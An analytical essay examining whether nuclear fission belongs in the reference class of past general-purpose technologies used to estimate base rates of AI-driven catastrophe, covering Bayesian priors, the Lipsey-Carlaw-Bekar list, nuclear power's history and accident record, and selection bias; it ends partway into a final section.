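# Whether to Count Nuclear Fission in Base Rates of Technological Catastrophe

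## How a list of past technologies becomes an estimate of risk

Some people judge the danger of artificial intelligence (AI) by the record of earlier technologies. They argue that steam power, electricity and the computer each changed most of the world's economy without wiping out humanity, so if AI is a technology of the same kind, the chance that it ends in disaster should be low. Their lists usually omit nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, although nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a technology that could cause a near-global disaster. There may be a sensible rule for excluding fission, or people may have left it out because it weakens the argument.

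A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. Forecasters use it as the starting estimate for a new case. An insurer with a new nineteen-year-old customer, for example, starts from the share of nineteen-year-old drivers who crashed last year, then asks about this particular driver. The usual defence of this method comes from the psychology of judgment. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a collection of reference classes for the risk from superhuman AI, cites a 1993 essay in which Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo held that estimates from past cases are much more likely to be realistic than estimates built from the details of the case at hand. It also cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's observation that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust.

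To get a starting estimate of the risk from AI, a forecaster lists the major technologies of the past, counts how many caused a catastrophe, and divides that count by the number of technologies on the list. The lists usually consist of general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of an economy, keep improving, and make many further inventions possible. The standard list, which Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar published in 2005, has 24 technologies and does not include fission.

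In public debate, people tend to draw conclusions from past technologies without calculating a rate of catastrophe. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), an article from a technology-policy think tank, counts "a half dozen or so" major general-purpose technologies in modern times, including electricity, fossil fuels, telecommunications and computing. It concludes that AI's risks will be manageable for the foreseeable future, as those of every important technology have been. The article leaves out fission without giving a reason. In *The Boring Truth About AI* (2024), Bhide does give a reason for separating AI from nuclear weapons and comparing it instead with slowly evolving technologies such as telephony and vaccines, which is that transformative technologies develop gradually and through the work of many people.

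Astral Codex Ten's blog post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, which criticizes this kind of calculation, gives the bluntest version of it, that there have been a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none killed humanity, so the base rate is about 0%. The post then offers a rival reference class. It argues that an intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent successor about a dozen times and that the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which makes the base rate about 100%. The dozen cases are doubtful, since a species can also disappear by gradually turning into the next one, and few people would call that a catastrophe. But the problem of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it, is real. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others and it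 helps to know which class a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. The same test works within a single class. If adding one technology to the list changes the estimate a good deal, whoever leaves it out should give a reason.

### Steinhardt's record of mass deaths

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, uses history more carefully than any of these. It starts from deaths and works back to causes, using Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and episodes of forced labour. Steinhardt divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began, and found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Seventeen of these lasted less than a decade and killed at least 1%, and all seventeen were famines, epidemics or wars. Eleven of them have happened since 1500, a rate of about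 2% a year.

Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe* puts the rate of events that kill 10% of humanity at 0.2% a year, or one every five centuries. Steinhardt got this figure by fitting a curve to the deadlier events. Along the curve, an event ten times as deadly is ten times as rare, so a rate of 2% a year for events that kill 1% of humanity becomes 0.2% for events that kill 10%. The table of events in a draft of the post has only two above 10%: the Black Death of 1346 to 1353, which killed about 27% of humanity, and the Plague of Justinian in the 540s, which killed about 15%. Two events in roughly two thousand years is 0.1% a year, so the 0.2% figure is probably of the right order of magnitude, but these two plagues are its only direct support at that severity.

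Steinhardt argues that because people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe of this size, the mere fact that a technology is new cannot raise the risk far above the base rate. Steinhardt allows one exception, for nuclear weapons, the technology most likely to have caused such a catastrophe. Technology does not seem to have been the direct culprit in most human catastrophes, Steinhardt writes, "though it could be in the event of a large-scale nuclear war."

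The number of past technological catastrophes depends partly on how events are classified. Steinhardt's table classifies the two world wars, which killed 1.1% and 3.1% of humanity, as "war", although the armies used industrial technology. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, an essay on the harm that past technological revolutions did to the people who lived through them, argues that wars and genocides became much worse after industrialization. A reader who attributed the Second World War to industrial technology would count it as a technological catastrophe at the 1% threshold, but would still count none at the 10% threshold.

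Steinhardt started from a base rate of 0.2% a year, which gives about a 5% chance over 25 years of an event that kills a tenth of humanity. Steinhardt expected AI to add another 10 percentage points because it shares properties with past causes of mass death. It can copy itself, as a pathogen can, and people could train it to coordinate in very large groups.

### Catastrophe and extinction

Killing a tenth of humanity and wiping out humanity are different outcomes, but arguments from the record of past technologies often switch between them. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the field, notes that global catastrophic risk has no single definition, so anyone counting catastrophes has to choose one. Here a global catastrophe is an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports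 on a survey that used nearly the same threshold, asking about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population. Extinction is a separate and much higher threshold, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise distinguishes it from a catastrophe from which humanity recovers.

Estimates of risk depend heavily on whether they cover catastrophe or only extinction. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in a 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. Among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, the medians were 9% and 1%. The distinction is essential for fission because someone may doubt that a nuclear war could kill everyone and still think that it could kill a tenth of humanity.

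### From a count to a probability

Dividing the number of catastrophes (0) by the number of technologies (24) gives a rate of zero, but 24 cases cannot show that a technology can never cause a catastrophe. The standard solution is to start with a prior, meaning what one believed about the rate before looking at the record, and then update it using the record.

A common choice is the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, also called the Jeffreys prior. It treats the true rate as unknown, allows every value between 0 and 1, and puts more weight near the two ends than in the middle: about a fifth of the belief lies on rates below 10%, and another fifth on rates above 90%. In plain words, it describes someone who has no idea whether technologies of this kind are nearly always safe or nearly always disastrous. After *k* catastrophes among *n* technologies, the average of the revised distribution is

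(*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

This is the same as adding one imaginary technology to the list and counting it as half a catastrophe. With 0 catastrophes among 24 technologies, the estimate is 0.5 / 25, or 2.0%.

That 2.0% is a chance per technology over the period the record covers. It is unrelated to Steinhardt's 2% a year, which is the rate of a smaller kind of disaster from any cause. Freitas-Groff applies the same prior to past inventions that might have looked threatening when they were new, and estimates a 0.6% to 6.3% chance of extinction within fifty years of such an invention, depending mostly on how many inventions qualify.

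Little of the 2.0% comes from history, because the prior supplies the entire half catastrophe in the numerator. A forecaster who initially treats every rate as equally likely would use (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2) instead and get 3.8%, nearly double, from the same 24 technologies. The length of the list matters as much. A hundred inventions without a catastrophe give 0.5%, while a list of six, about the number that ITIF has in mind, gives 7%. A short list of only the most important technologies is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a long one.

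Freitas-Groff also calculates how high the true rate could be before a record with no catastrophes became less than 1% likely. For *n* technologies, the answer is 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*), which is 17.5% when *n* is 24. Even if every major technology had carried a one-in-six chance of catastrophe, a run of 24 without one would have had slightly more than a 1% chance. The record is evidence against the idea that most major technologies end in catastrophe, but it is much less useful for telling whether the rate is 1% or 10%. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* similarly argues that technological revolutions are so few and so different from each other that a forecaster's views about what has changed could easily outweigh the base rate.

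None of the 24 technologies caused a global catastrophe or extinction, so the formula returns 2.0% for both, although extinction must be less likely. The count of extinctions could only have been zero, since nobody would be left to make the list after one. For extinction, the 2.0% is therefore better read as a ceiling. Freitas-Groff says much the same of extinction estimates based on past inventions, which ignore everything else people know, including that humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years. The method is more informative for global catastrophe, which is also where fission could change the count.

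### Fission and the two questions it raises

Fission begins when a neutron strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom, usually uranium-235 or plutonium-239. The nucleus splits into two lighter ones, releasing two or three neutrons and millions of times more energy per atom than burning a fuel does. Those neutrons can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. In a reactor, operators hold the reaction steady, so that each fission leads on average to one more, and the heat makes steam that drives a turbine. In a weapon, each fission leads to more than one, and the reaction grows so fast that it causes an explosion. Hydrogen bombs get much of their energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, but they count as fission weapons here because they need a fission explosion to start the fusion. Reactors and weapons also share some of the same industry, since plants that enrich uranium for reactors can enrich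 it further for bombs. Reactors are used to make electricity, while weapons have mostly sat in silos and submarines since the United States dropped two on Japan in 1945.

Whether fission belongs on the list depends on the inclusion rule, the stated test that decides whether a technology enters the reference class. Fission may well be excluded by a rule about economic reach, but it would be hard to exclude under one about the power to do harm. The rule also has to suit the question, and a test that economists devised to explain growth was not meant for estimating the risk of mass death.

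If fission goes on the list, it needs a score between 0 for no catastrophe and 1 for a full one. No nuclear war has killed a tenth of humanity, so fission scores 0 in a simple count, as the steam engine does. But there was a series of near-launches during the Cold War, incidents in which nuclear weapons might have been launched through error or in a crisis. Someone who thinks the world escaped by luck will want a score above 0. The formula accepts fractions for *k*, and with only 24 other entries, all of them zeros, even a modest fraction noticeably changes the result.

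## The standard list of 24 technologies and the criteria that leave fission out

Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, the economists who drew up the standard list, wanted to explain modern Western living standards. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), they argued that technological revolutions over the past 10,000 years drove the growth behind them. They thought a technology could matter mainly through applications that came much later. Mokyr (2006), an economic historian who reviewed the book, noted that they considered even steam power a fairly minor factor in the Industrial Revolution.

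The list begins with the domestication of plants, the domestication of animals, the smelting of ore, the wheel, writing, bronze and iron. The water wheel, the three-masted sailing ship and printing follow. The entries from the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries are the factory system, the steam engine, the railway, the iron steamship, the internal combustion engine and electricity. Those from the twentieth century are the motor vehicle, the airplane, mass production, the computer, lean production, the internet and biotechnology. The last entry is nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules.

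Some copies of the list include money instead of nanotechnology, which also makes 24. The version with nanotechnology matches the book. *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity* (Ruttan, 2008) cites pages 214 to 216 of the book on how nanotechnology might change the production of all materials. Replacing money with nanotechnology is slightly awkward for a base rate, because money has had thousands of years in which to cause a catastrophe and nanotechnology had hardly started by 2005. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* (Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, 2018) still described both nanotechnology and biotechnology as "emerging". A forecaster who dropped those two as unfinished would get 0.5 / 23, or 2.2%, instead of 2.0%.

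The 2018 paper sets out the three economists' criteria in detail but does not mention nuclear power, which Ruttan counts among the important general-purpose technologies of the twentieth century. Readers have to infer from the criteria why fission is not on the list.

### Six characteristics, applied to fission

Bekar and colleagues count a technology as general-purpose only if it has all six characteristics they list. They did not apply this test to fission, so the verdicts in the last two columns below are one reasonable reading of the criteria.

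| Characteristic | What it requires | Reactors | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting technologies | The technology develops together with those that go into making and running it | Yes: enrichment, fuel, cooling and control systems | Yes: enrichment, precision explosives, missiles |
| Technologies it enables | Many later inventions would be impossible or uneconomic without it | A few, such as submarines that stay under water for months | Few with civilian uses |
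| Transformative effects | Some of those inventions change the economy, and often politics and society | Weak | Strong in politics and strategy, weak in the economy |
| No close substitutes | For many or most of its uses, nothing else will do | No for electricity, yes for long-range submarines | Yes |
| Wide array of applications | It has many uses, or one use that matters across most of the economy | Doubtful: mainly electricity | No |
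| Crude beginnings | It starts out simple and becomes more complex and capable | Yes | Yes |

Fission easily meets two of these criteria. Reactors need a whole industry around them, and they have developed a great deal: the first one, in Chicago in 1942, initially ran at about half a watt, while a large modern reactor supplies more than a billion watts of electricity. Weapons had more transformative effects than reactors, since they changed how the great powers deal with each other. But the list is meant for technologies that also reshape production and trade, and the bomb did little of that.

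### Whether anything else could do the job

The requirement that a technology have no close substitutes is the strongest reason for leaving reactors off the list. A technology meets it only if no other combination of technologies can produce the application and the larger system would not work without it.

Bekar and colleagues illustrate a technology's generality by imagining a world that loses electricity and has to fall back on the next best thing. Semaphore and a fast postal service could partly replace the telephone, but nothing could replace computers, the internet or electron microscopes. The number of technologies that would vanish is a rough measure of how general electricity has become.

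For reactors, by contrast, the same exercise gives a short list of losses. Power companies would burn more coal and gas, or build more dams and wind farms. Electricity would cost more in some countries and carbon emissions would rise, but almost everything people plug into a wall would still work. Navies would lose submarines that can stay submerged for months, and hospitals would need other sources for some of their radioactive isotopes.

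A reactor's main use is also indirect, since it only makes steam for a turbine, as a coal furnace does. The authors treat the steam turbine as a complement to electricity, not as part of it, and a reactor seems to belong in the same category. Electricity, which is already on the list, would then get the credit for everything that nuclear electricity powers.

*Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure* (Cave, Waterson and Battisti, 2023) rejects the requirement because almost every technology that people would call general-purpose has substitutes. Gas companies competed with electricity companies for the household market in the 1930s, yet people still count electricity as general-purpose. In 2007 Carlaw and Lipsey, who helped compile the list, observed in *A General Theory of Sustained Growth with Co-Existing GPTs* (GPT stands for general-purpose technology) that technologies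 of the same class, such as power sources, typically compete with each other. Steam competed with the water wheel, and electricity later competed with steam, so a rule that disqualified any technology with a serious competitor would exclude all three.

A more workable reading counts the uses of a technology that have no good alternative. Steam engines opened up many sites and industries because they could power factories far from any river, where water wheels could not. Fission's only such uses are submarines and a handful of specialised applications. Reactors still fail on this reading, though by less than they would under a strict test.

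The requirement about substitutes appears in a paper published thirteen years after the list, so it may not be why the list originally left out fission. Cave and colleagues give the authors' 1998 criteria as room for improvement, a wide variety of uses, and two kinds of complementarity with other technologies and inputs. The book's definition was similar, and neither version included a test of substitutes. In 2005, then, fission would have had to fail mainly on breadth of use.

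Other definitions of a general-purpose technology would probably leave fission out too, since nearly all of them require broad use. The criteria in Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) include wide adoption and abundant follow-on innovations. They contrast such technologies with the light bulb, which raised productivity while people were adopting it and then stopped adding to growth. A reactor looks more like the light bulb in this respect. It supplies electricity, which customers already had, and getting that electricity from uranium does not lead them to invent new machines.

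Nuclear weapons had no substitute, because nothing else could destroy a city in seconds with a single bomb. Requiring only that a technology have no substitutes would therefore give a forecaster grounds to exclude reactors but not weapons, which are left out because they have so few uses.

### Technologies that had the potential but did not spread

Hydrogen fuel cells are the closest thing to a precedent for reactors in the 2018 paper. A fuel cell combines hydrogen with oxygen to produce electricity and could in principle power vehicles, buildings and portable machines. Bekar and colleagues say fuel cells have many of the characteristics that give a technology the potential to qualify, but leave them out because nobody had made them efficient enough to spread through the economy.

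Reactors got much further than fuel cells, since they have supplied power to national grids for decades. But the comparison shows that the authors judge a technology by what it has become rather than by what its inventors hoped for. Early enthusiasts expected fission to provide cheap power for nearly everything, and if it had, it would have a much better claim to a place on the list. It could still earn one, because the authors accept that a technology may begin with narrow uses and grow into a general one, as the computer did between 1950 and 1990.

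This rule is sensible for an economist, because a technology that few people use cannot explain much growth. It is a problem when estimating risk, because whether a technology spreads depends partly on whether people think it is safe. If they fear it, governments regulate it more heavily, fewer companies build it, and it may never become common enough to qualify. The technologies that do qualify therefore tend to be ones that people considered safe enough to use widely, and the low rate of catastrophe among them is partly a result of that selection. This makes the record look safer than technology in general, though the size of the bias is hard to judge because cost can also stop a technology from spreading, as it did with fuel cells.

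### How firm the boundary is

The criteria were applied strictly to other technologies only up to a point, which weakens the case for excluding fission.

Lasers are the clearest example of a technology that passes the 2018 test but is not among the 24. Bekar and colleagues say that lasers have all six characteristics, since astronomers, shops and hospitals all depend on them and they made many new developments possible. But they also note that lasers fitted into the existing economy, and the book probably reserved its list for technologies that transformed the economy. That distinction is reasonable, but it means that the 24 are not a complete list of the technologies that pass the test. It is also a little hard to reconcile with the requirement of transformative effects, which lasers meet and reactors arguably do not.

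The three-masted sailing ship fits more comfortably under the broader of the authors' two definitions, which is the one they prefer. The narrower definition requires a technology to have "many uses across most of the economy", while the broader one requires only that it be "widely used across most of the economy". They are otherwise identical. A ship has mostly one use, which is moving things from one place to another. The broader definition also makes it easier to include railways and printing. Some readers objected to the ship, and the authors answered by going through all six characteristics, noting among other things that nothing else could cross an ocean until the iron steamship arrived.

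Fission does not meet even the broader definition that admits the three-masted ship, because that definition still requires the technology itself to be in wide use. Fission's defenders might argue that every industry needs energy, which is the one thing reactors produce, but a factory can get electricity without a reactor. Merchants in many trades, by contrast, had to send their goods by three-masted ship to sell them overseas.

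Mokyr had already complained about the boundary in his review of the book, asking why the wheel and the engine belong but the pulley, the lever and the ball-bearing do not. The screw is also missing, although almost every machine uses screws. Bekar and colleagues later ruled out screws because they have close substitutes. This is not very convincing, since nails, rivets and glue can replace screws only in some jobs, just as gas could replace electricity only for some tasks in a 1930s kitchen.

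The paper argues that technologies form a continuum from the very specific to the very general, and that wherever one draws the line, some will be "almost, but not quite" on the right side of it. Reactors fit that description. The paper also argues that it is generally impossible to prove that a technology does not qualify, because a historian may have overlooked some of its effects, unless its uses are few enough to list in full. Reactors come fairly close to that exception, so their exclusion is better supported than most.

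Statistics have not settled the borderline cases either. In 2004 Moser and Nicholas used patent citations to test electricity, usually the first example people give, and concluded that electrical patents were less general than those in some other fields. Bekar and colleagues replied that inventors of washing machines or televisions seldom cite electricity as a requirement, so the citations miss most of electricity's influence. They knew of no quantitative data covering their own six characteristics, so for now a technology's place on the list is a matter of historical judgment.

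Most of these disputes hardly affect an estimate of risk. Adding lasers, which have caused no catastrophe, lowers it from 2.0% to 1.9%. The total length of the list matters more. Some economists recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution, and three technologies without a catastrophe would give 0.5 / 4, or 12.5%. Bekar and colleagues chose a longer list so that they could study how such technologies compete with and replace each other, and because a class of two or three would have few applications. Those are good reasons when building a model of growth, but they have no bearing on whether 2% or 12.5% is the better guide to the chance of a catastrophe.

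### Field's objection to the whole category

The economic historian Alexander Field doubted that the category was worth having. In *A Great Leap Forward* (2011), which Bekar and colleagues quote, he pointed out that an invention with a single purpose can have enormous effects, as the cotton gin did, while one with many uses can be trivial, like the felt-tipped pen. Bekar and colleagues replied that the pen has plenty of close substitutes. They conceded the point about the cotton gin, saying that nothing in their theory prevents other technologies from having some of the same effects.

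That concession matters more for catastrophes than for growth. If a technology can transform an economy without being general-purpose, it can surely kill a great many people without being general-purpose, because it could do so even if its only use were as a weapon.

Field also asked whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to belong in one class. The authors replied that all three share the six characteristics, and that every theory has to leave things out. Economists put firms into groups such as monopolies and oligopolies, although no two firms are alike, because the groups help explain how firms behave in different markets. The authors argue that their category is likewise justified because it is useful in models of growth.

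This seems right as a defence of the category in economics, but it doesn't support using the category to forecast catastrophes, because the authors themselves say that different levels of abstraction suit different questions. A reference class is useful when its members resemble the new case in ways that affect the outcome. Steam and computing may both raise output for a century by making other inventions possible, yet share nothing that would help predict a disaster. Someone who takes the list as evidence about AI has to argue separately that breadth of use is related to danger. It might be, since everyday use gives people many chances to notice and fix a technology's faults, though it also gives a fault more places to do harm.

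### Technology as a source of economic value

The definition of technology may rule out weapons before any of the six characteristics is applied. Bekar and colleagues use the 2005 book's definition, "the set of ideas specifying all activities that create economic value". This covers the knowledge of how to run a reactor, since a reactor produces something that people buy, but not the knowledge of how to destroy a city, at least on the ordinary understanding of economic value.

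This is a respectable reason for leaving weapons out, and it does not depend on how safe they have been. An economist applying the definition in 1946 would have excluded nuclear weapons without knowing what would happen next, and would have had to exclude them even after a nuclear war. The reason also does not seem to have been made up for nuclear weapons, since the list omits gunpowder too.

Someone could argue that the knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb counts as a technology under this definition, because governments pay for weapons and deterring an attack is a valuable service. It would still not be a general-purpose technology, since a few governments keep nuclear weapons for essentially one purpose and the rest of the economy has no use for them.

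The rule also allows technologies that armies use. Bekar and colleagues include "fighting machines" among the uses of the three-masted ship and credit bronze with making organised warfare possible. They also list the slave trade and European colonialism among the ship's effects. Ships also brought European diseases that killed a large part of the population of the Americas, but over generations, which is too slow to count as a global catastrophe. The list therefore includes technologies that did terrible harm, but it leaves out any whose main purpose is to do harm. That makes it a poor sample for measuring danger, just as a list of the most valuable farm animals would be a poor sample for measuring how dangerous animals are, even though some of them occasionally kill people.

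The record of the 24 technologies is better evidence on the narrower question of how often a technology that people adopt throughout the economy, for what it produces, goes on to cause a catastrophe. That record has some relevance to AI in offices and factories, but much less to AI that a government develops as a weapon, because the list includes no technology developed that way.

Fission is hard to fit into this scheme because it is both a source of power and a weapon. The scheme defines a technology as a body of knowledge, not a particular machine, and allows for a "closely related group of technologies". It also separates technologies from the general principles behind them. Understanding the genetic code was a principle, for example, and biotechnology became a technology only when biologists learned to cut and join DNA. By analogy, the physics of the chain reaction is a principle, and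 reactors and bombs are two technologies built on it, so an economist can assess the reactor alone. But reactors and bombs share much of their knowledge and some of their industrial plant, so they could equally be called a closely related group. A forecaster who decides that reactors belong on the list would then have to explain why the weapons should stay off it.

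## Civil nuclear power: a technology that some economists do count

At least one prominent economist of technology has counted nuclear energy as a general-purpose technology. Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, discusses six: mass production with interchangeable parts, aircraft, nuclear energy, computers and semiconductors, the internet, and the space industries. Ruttan chose them as case studies to show how much American industry owed to military research and purchasing, not as a complete list. In a lecture of the same name that October, Ruttan left out mass production and counted semiconductors separately from computers, which again made six.

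Ruttan calls them general-purpose because they had a pervasive effect on new products and productivity across many American industries. The chapter on nuclear energy contains little evidence of such an effect. It mostly describes how reactors came to exist, and Ruttan concludes that they are the clearest case of a general-purpose technology that nobody would have developed without the military. On this account, only the threat of a German bomb could have persuaded the United States to pay for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first nuclear weapons. Power companies later depended on enrichment plants that the government had built for weapons, and they settled on a type of water-cooled reactor that the Navy had wanted for submarines.

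The economic growth described in the chapter comes from electricity in general. Ruttan credits the electric power industry with much of America's growth in the first half of the twentieth century, and says that people at mid-century hoped nuclear energy would make the industry a major source of growth again, but it did not. He adds in both the book and the lecture that no alternative way of generating electricity, including nuclear power, seemed likely to cut costs enough to do this. In his 2008 paper, Ruttan still counts nuclear power as a general-purpose technology, although he expects such technologies to keep improving and to lower costs in their own industry, and the cost of building American reactors had risen steeply.

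Brauer (2007), reviewing the book in *Review article*, doubted that nuclear energy qualified, since it supplied only 20% of American electricity in 2004 and 8% of all the energy the country used. Market share is an odd test of generality, because a fifth of a nation's electricity reaches every kind of business. The stronger objection is that a reactor only replaces a furnace. According to Ruttan, the power companies also assumed that a reactor was "just another way to boil water".

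This is fairly weak support for adding reactors to the standard list, and the industry's military origins are another reason not to count reactors separately from weapons.

### The hopes of the 1950s and what followed

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower committed the United States to developing civilian nuclear power. Enthusiasts predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Ruttan recounts that people also expected it to be cheap enough to make hydrogen fuel from water. The government spent heavily on breeder reactors, which were supposed to produce more fuel than they consumed. It gave up its demonstration plant in 1984, after it became clear that a commercial version would not be ready before 2025.

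Engineers had equally large plans for nuclear propulsion. The first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, went to sea in 1955. Navies still use reactors in submarines and aircraft carriers, and Russia uses them in icebreakers. The United States also tried to build a nuclear-powered bomber, but the shielding the crew needed was extremely heavy, and President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961. The American nuclear-powered merchant ship Savannah entered service in 1962 but cost too much to run.

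Some physicists wanted to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering. The American programme, Project Plowshare, considered blasting out a harbour in Alaska and a new canal across Central America. A test in Nevada in 1962 dug a crater about 100 metres deep and nearly 400 metres wide, but it spread fallout as far as the Midwest. Later explosions freed natural gas from rock, but the gas was slightly radioactive. The Americans stopped in the 1970s. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred such explosions, a few of them to seal burning gas wells, and stopped in 1988.

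Electricity was the only one of these uses to become a large civilian business. Reactor output grew quickly in the 1970s and 1980s and then levelled off. Nuclear power's share of world electricity peaked at 17.5% in 1996 and was 8.8% in 2025, according to *Nuclear power’s quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026), a critic's summary of an annual survey of the industry. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, gives nearly the same figures in its *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026), so the decline is not in dispute.

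Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen even though reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), because total electricity supply has grown much faster. Renewables and nuclear power had similar shares in 2000. By 2025 renewables supplied 34%, according to *The world is getting more of its electricity from renewables but less* (Ritchie and Arriagada, 2026).

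Governments and companies are now trying to revive the industry. Thirty-eight countries have endorsed a pledge, first made in 2023, to triple nuclear capacity by 2050. The World Nuclear Association calculates that to meet that goal, builders would have to start reactors at about six times the current rate by the mid-2030s. Green reports that 73 reactors were under construction in July 2026, the most since 1987, though 37 of them were in China and the total was less than a third of the 234 in 1979. By June, the pledge had produced one final investment decision, for two reactors in Britain, according to *The state of nuclear power in 2026* (nuclear-news, 2026), a repost of an essay by the economist John Quiggin. *The Nuclear Renaissance* (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026) lists contracts that large technology companies have signed for nuclear power. If all these plans succeeded, reactors would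 recover some of their lost share of electricity generation, but their main product would still be electricity.

### The accident record

The worst American accident happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactivity. Official studies found no detectable deaths and estimated that the two million people living nearby received, on average, a smaller dose than from a chest X-ray. A few researchers have argued that the doses were higher and that cancer rose downwind. The plant's other reactor ran until 2019. Couture and van de Wiel expect it to restart in late 2027, and Microsoft has agreed to buy its power for twenty years once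 it does.

Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. In April 1986 operators were running a low-power test on a type of reactor whose power rose when its cooling water boiled. The power surged, and an explosion destroyed the reactor, which had no containment building. The fire burned for about ten days. About 30 workers and firefighters died within a few months.

Estimates of the later deaths vary widely. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of the three worst-affected countries, estimated up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. A 2006 report for Green members of the European Parliament estimated 30,000 to 60,000 worldwide, and Greenpeace estimated about 93,000.

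The disagreement is mostly about very small doses. The report for the Greens added up the doses of everyone affected, including people in distant countries, and got 600,000 person-sieverts (the sievert measures radiation dose by its expected harm). It then assumed a 5% to 10% risk of fatal cancer per sievert:

600,000 × 0.05 = 30,000 deaths

600,000 × 0.10 = 60,000 deaths

This assumes that risk shrinks in proportion to the dose and never reaches zero, so tiny risks to hundreds of millions of people add up to a large number of cases. Regulators commonly make the same assumption when they set limits. Nobody can check the total by counting, because the extra cases would be undetectable among the far larger number of cancers that occur anyway.

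In March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and a tsunami flooded its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, and the Japanese government has accepted that radiation caused one later death, that of a worker with lung cancer. The evacuation did much more harm. Fukushima Prefecture attributes about 2,300 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster, many of them among elderly people moved out of hospitals and nursing homes. It is debatable whether to blame the reactors for these deaths, since some experts think the evacuation went well beyond what the radiation justified.

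Reactors have generated very roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours since the 1950s, so every thousand deaths adds about 0.01 deaths per terawatt-hour. The Chernobyl Forum's estimate of 4,000 deaths and Fukushima's 2,300 together give 0.06. Replacing the Forum's estimate with Greenpeace's gives about 1. Our World in Data, a research site, gives a lower figure of 0.03, which leaves out most of the projected cancers from Chernobyl. Its figures for coal and gas are about 25 and 3, mainly because of air pollution. The highest nuclear figure is about thirty times the lowest but still below the figure for gas.

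No plausible death count comes near a global catastrophe. Even 93,000 deaths would be about 0.002% of the people alive in 1986, far short of 10%. There are also physical reasons to think a power station could not do that much harm. Its fuel usually contains only 3% to 5% uranium-235, which is too dilute to explode like a bomb, and the explosion at Chernobyl was mainly due to steam. The reactors' score of 0 therefore depends much less on luck than a 0 for nuclear weapons would.

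Adding reactors alone to the standard list lowers the estimate from 2.0% to 1.9%, just as adding lasers would. Chernobyl does not change this result, because the formula counts only global catastrophes.

### Why a list of widespread technologies may look too safe

The history of reactors matters more for what it suggests about technologies not on the list. If fear keeps dangerous technologies from spreading, the list contains too few of them. The size of this selection effect depends on how much less often dangerous technologies spread than safe ones.

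Suppose that inventors produce 1,000 technologies and that 100 of them are dangerous, meaning that they would cause a catastrophe if people used them freely. Governments restrict most of the dangerous ones, and only 20 (20%) become widespread. Of the 900 safe technologies, 720 (80%) become widespread. A list of every widespread technology would then have 740 entries, of which 20, or 2.7%, are dangerous. The rate among all inventions is 10%, nearly four times as high.

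With only 24 names, the historian could easily miss the problem. The table holds the share of inventions that are dangerous at 10% and the share of safe ones that spread at 80%, and varies only the share of dangerous ones that spread.

| Dangerous technologies that become widespread | Dangerous share of the list | Chance that 24 entries include none |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, as for safe ones | 10% | 8% |
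| 40% | 5.3% | 27% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 52% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 85% |

If one invention in ten were dangerous, a list of 24 chosen without restriction would very likely include at least one dangerous technology. With the restriction in the example, the list would be slightly more likely than not to include none.

A forecaster who knew the strength of the restriction could correct for it. If dangerous technologies are a quarter as likely to spread as safe ones, the odds of danger among all inventions are four times the odds among those on the list. The 2.0% estimate, or odds of 1 to 49, would then become odds of 4 to 49, or 7.5%.

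Whether to make the correction depends on how widely the technology is used. The higher number suits an invention that has only just appeared. For a technology already in wide use, such as AI, one could argue for the lower number, because the technologies on the list also spread. This argument works only if people were as cautious about letting AI spread as they had been about earlier technologies. If they adopted AI before finding out how dangerous it was, its wide use is little evidence that it is safe.

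All of these percentages except the 2.0% are invented. Cars give us reason to doubt that restriction is usually so effective, since they kill over a million people a year and almost every country has let them spread. Those deaths are not a global catastrophe, but they show that people will tolerate a lot of visible harm from something useful. Restriction can also work only on dangers that people notice in time.

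### Whether fear or cost held reactors back

If reactors stalled only because of their high cost, their history does not support the idea that restriction has made the list look too safe.

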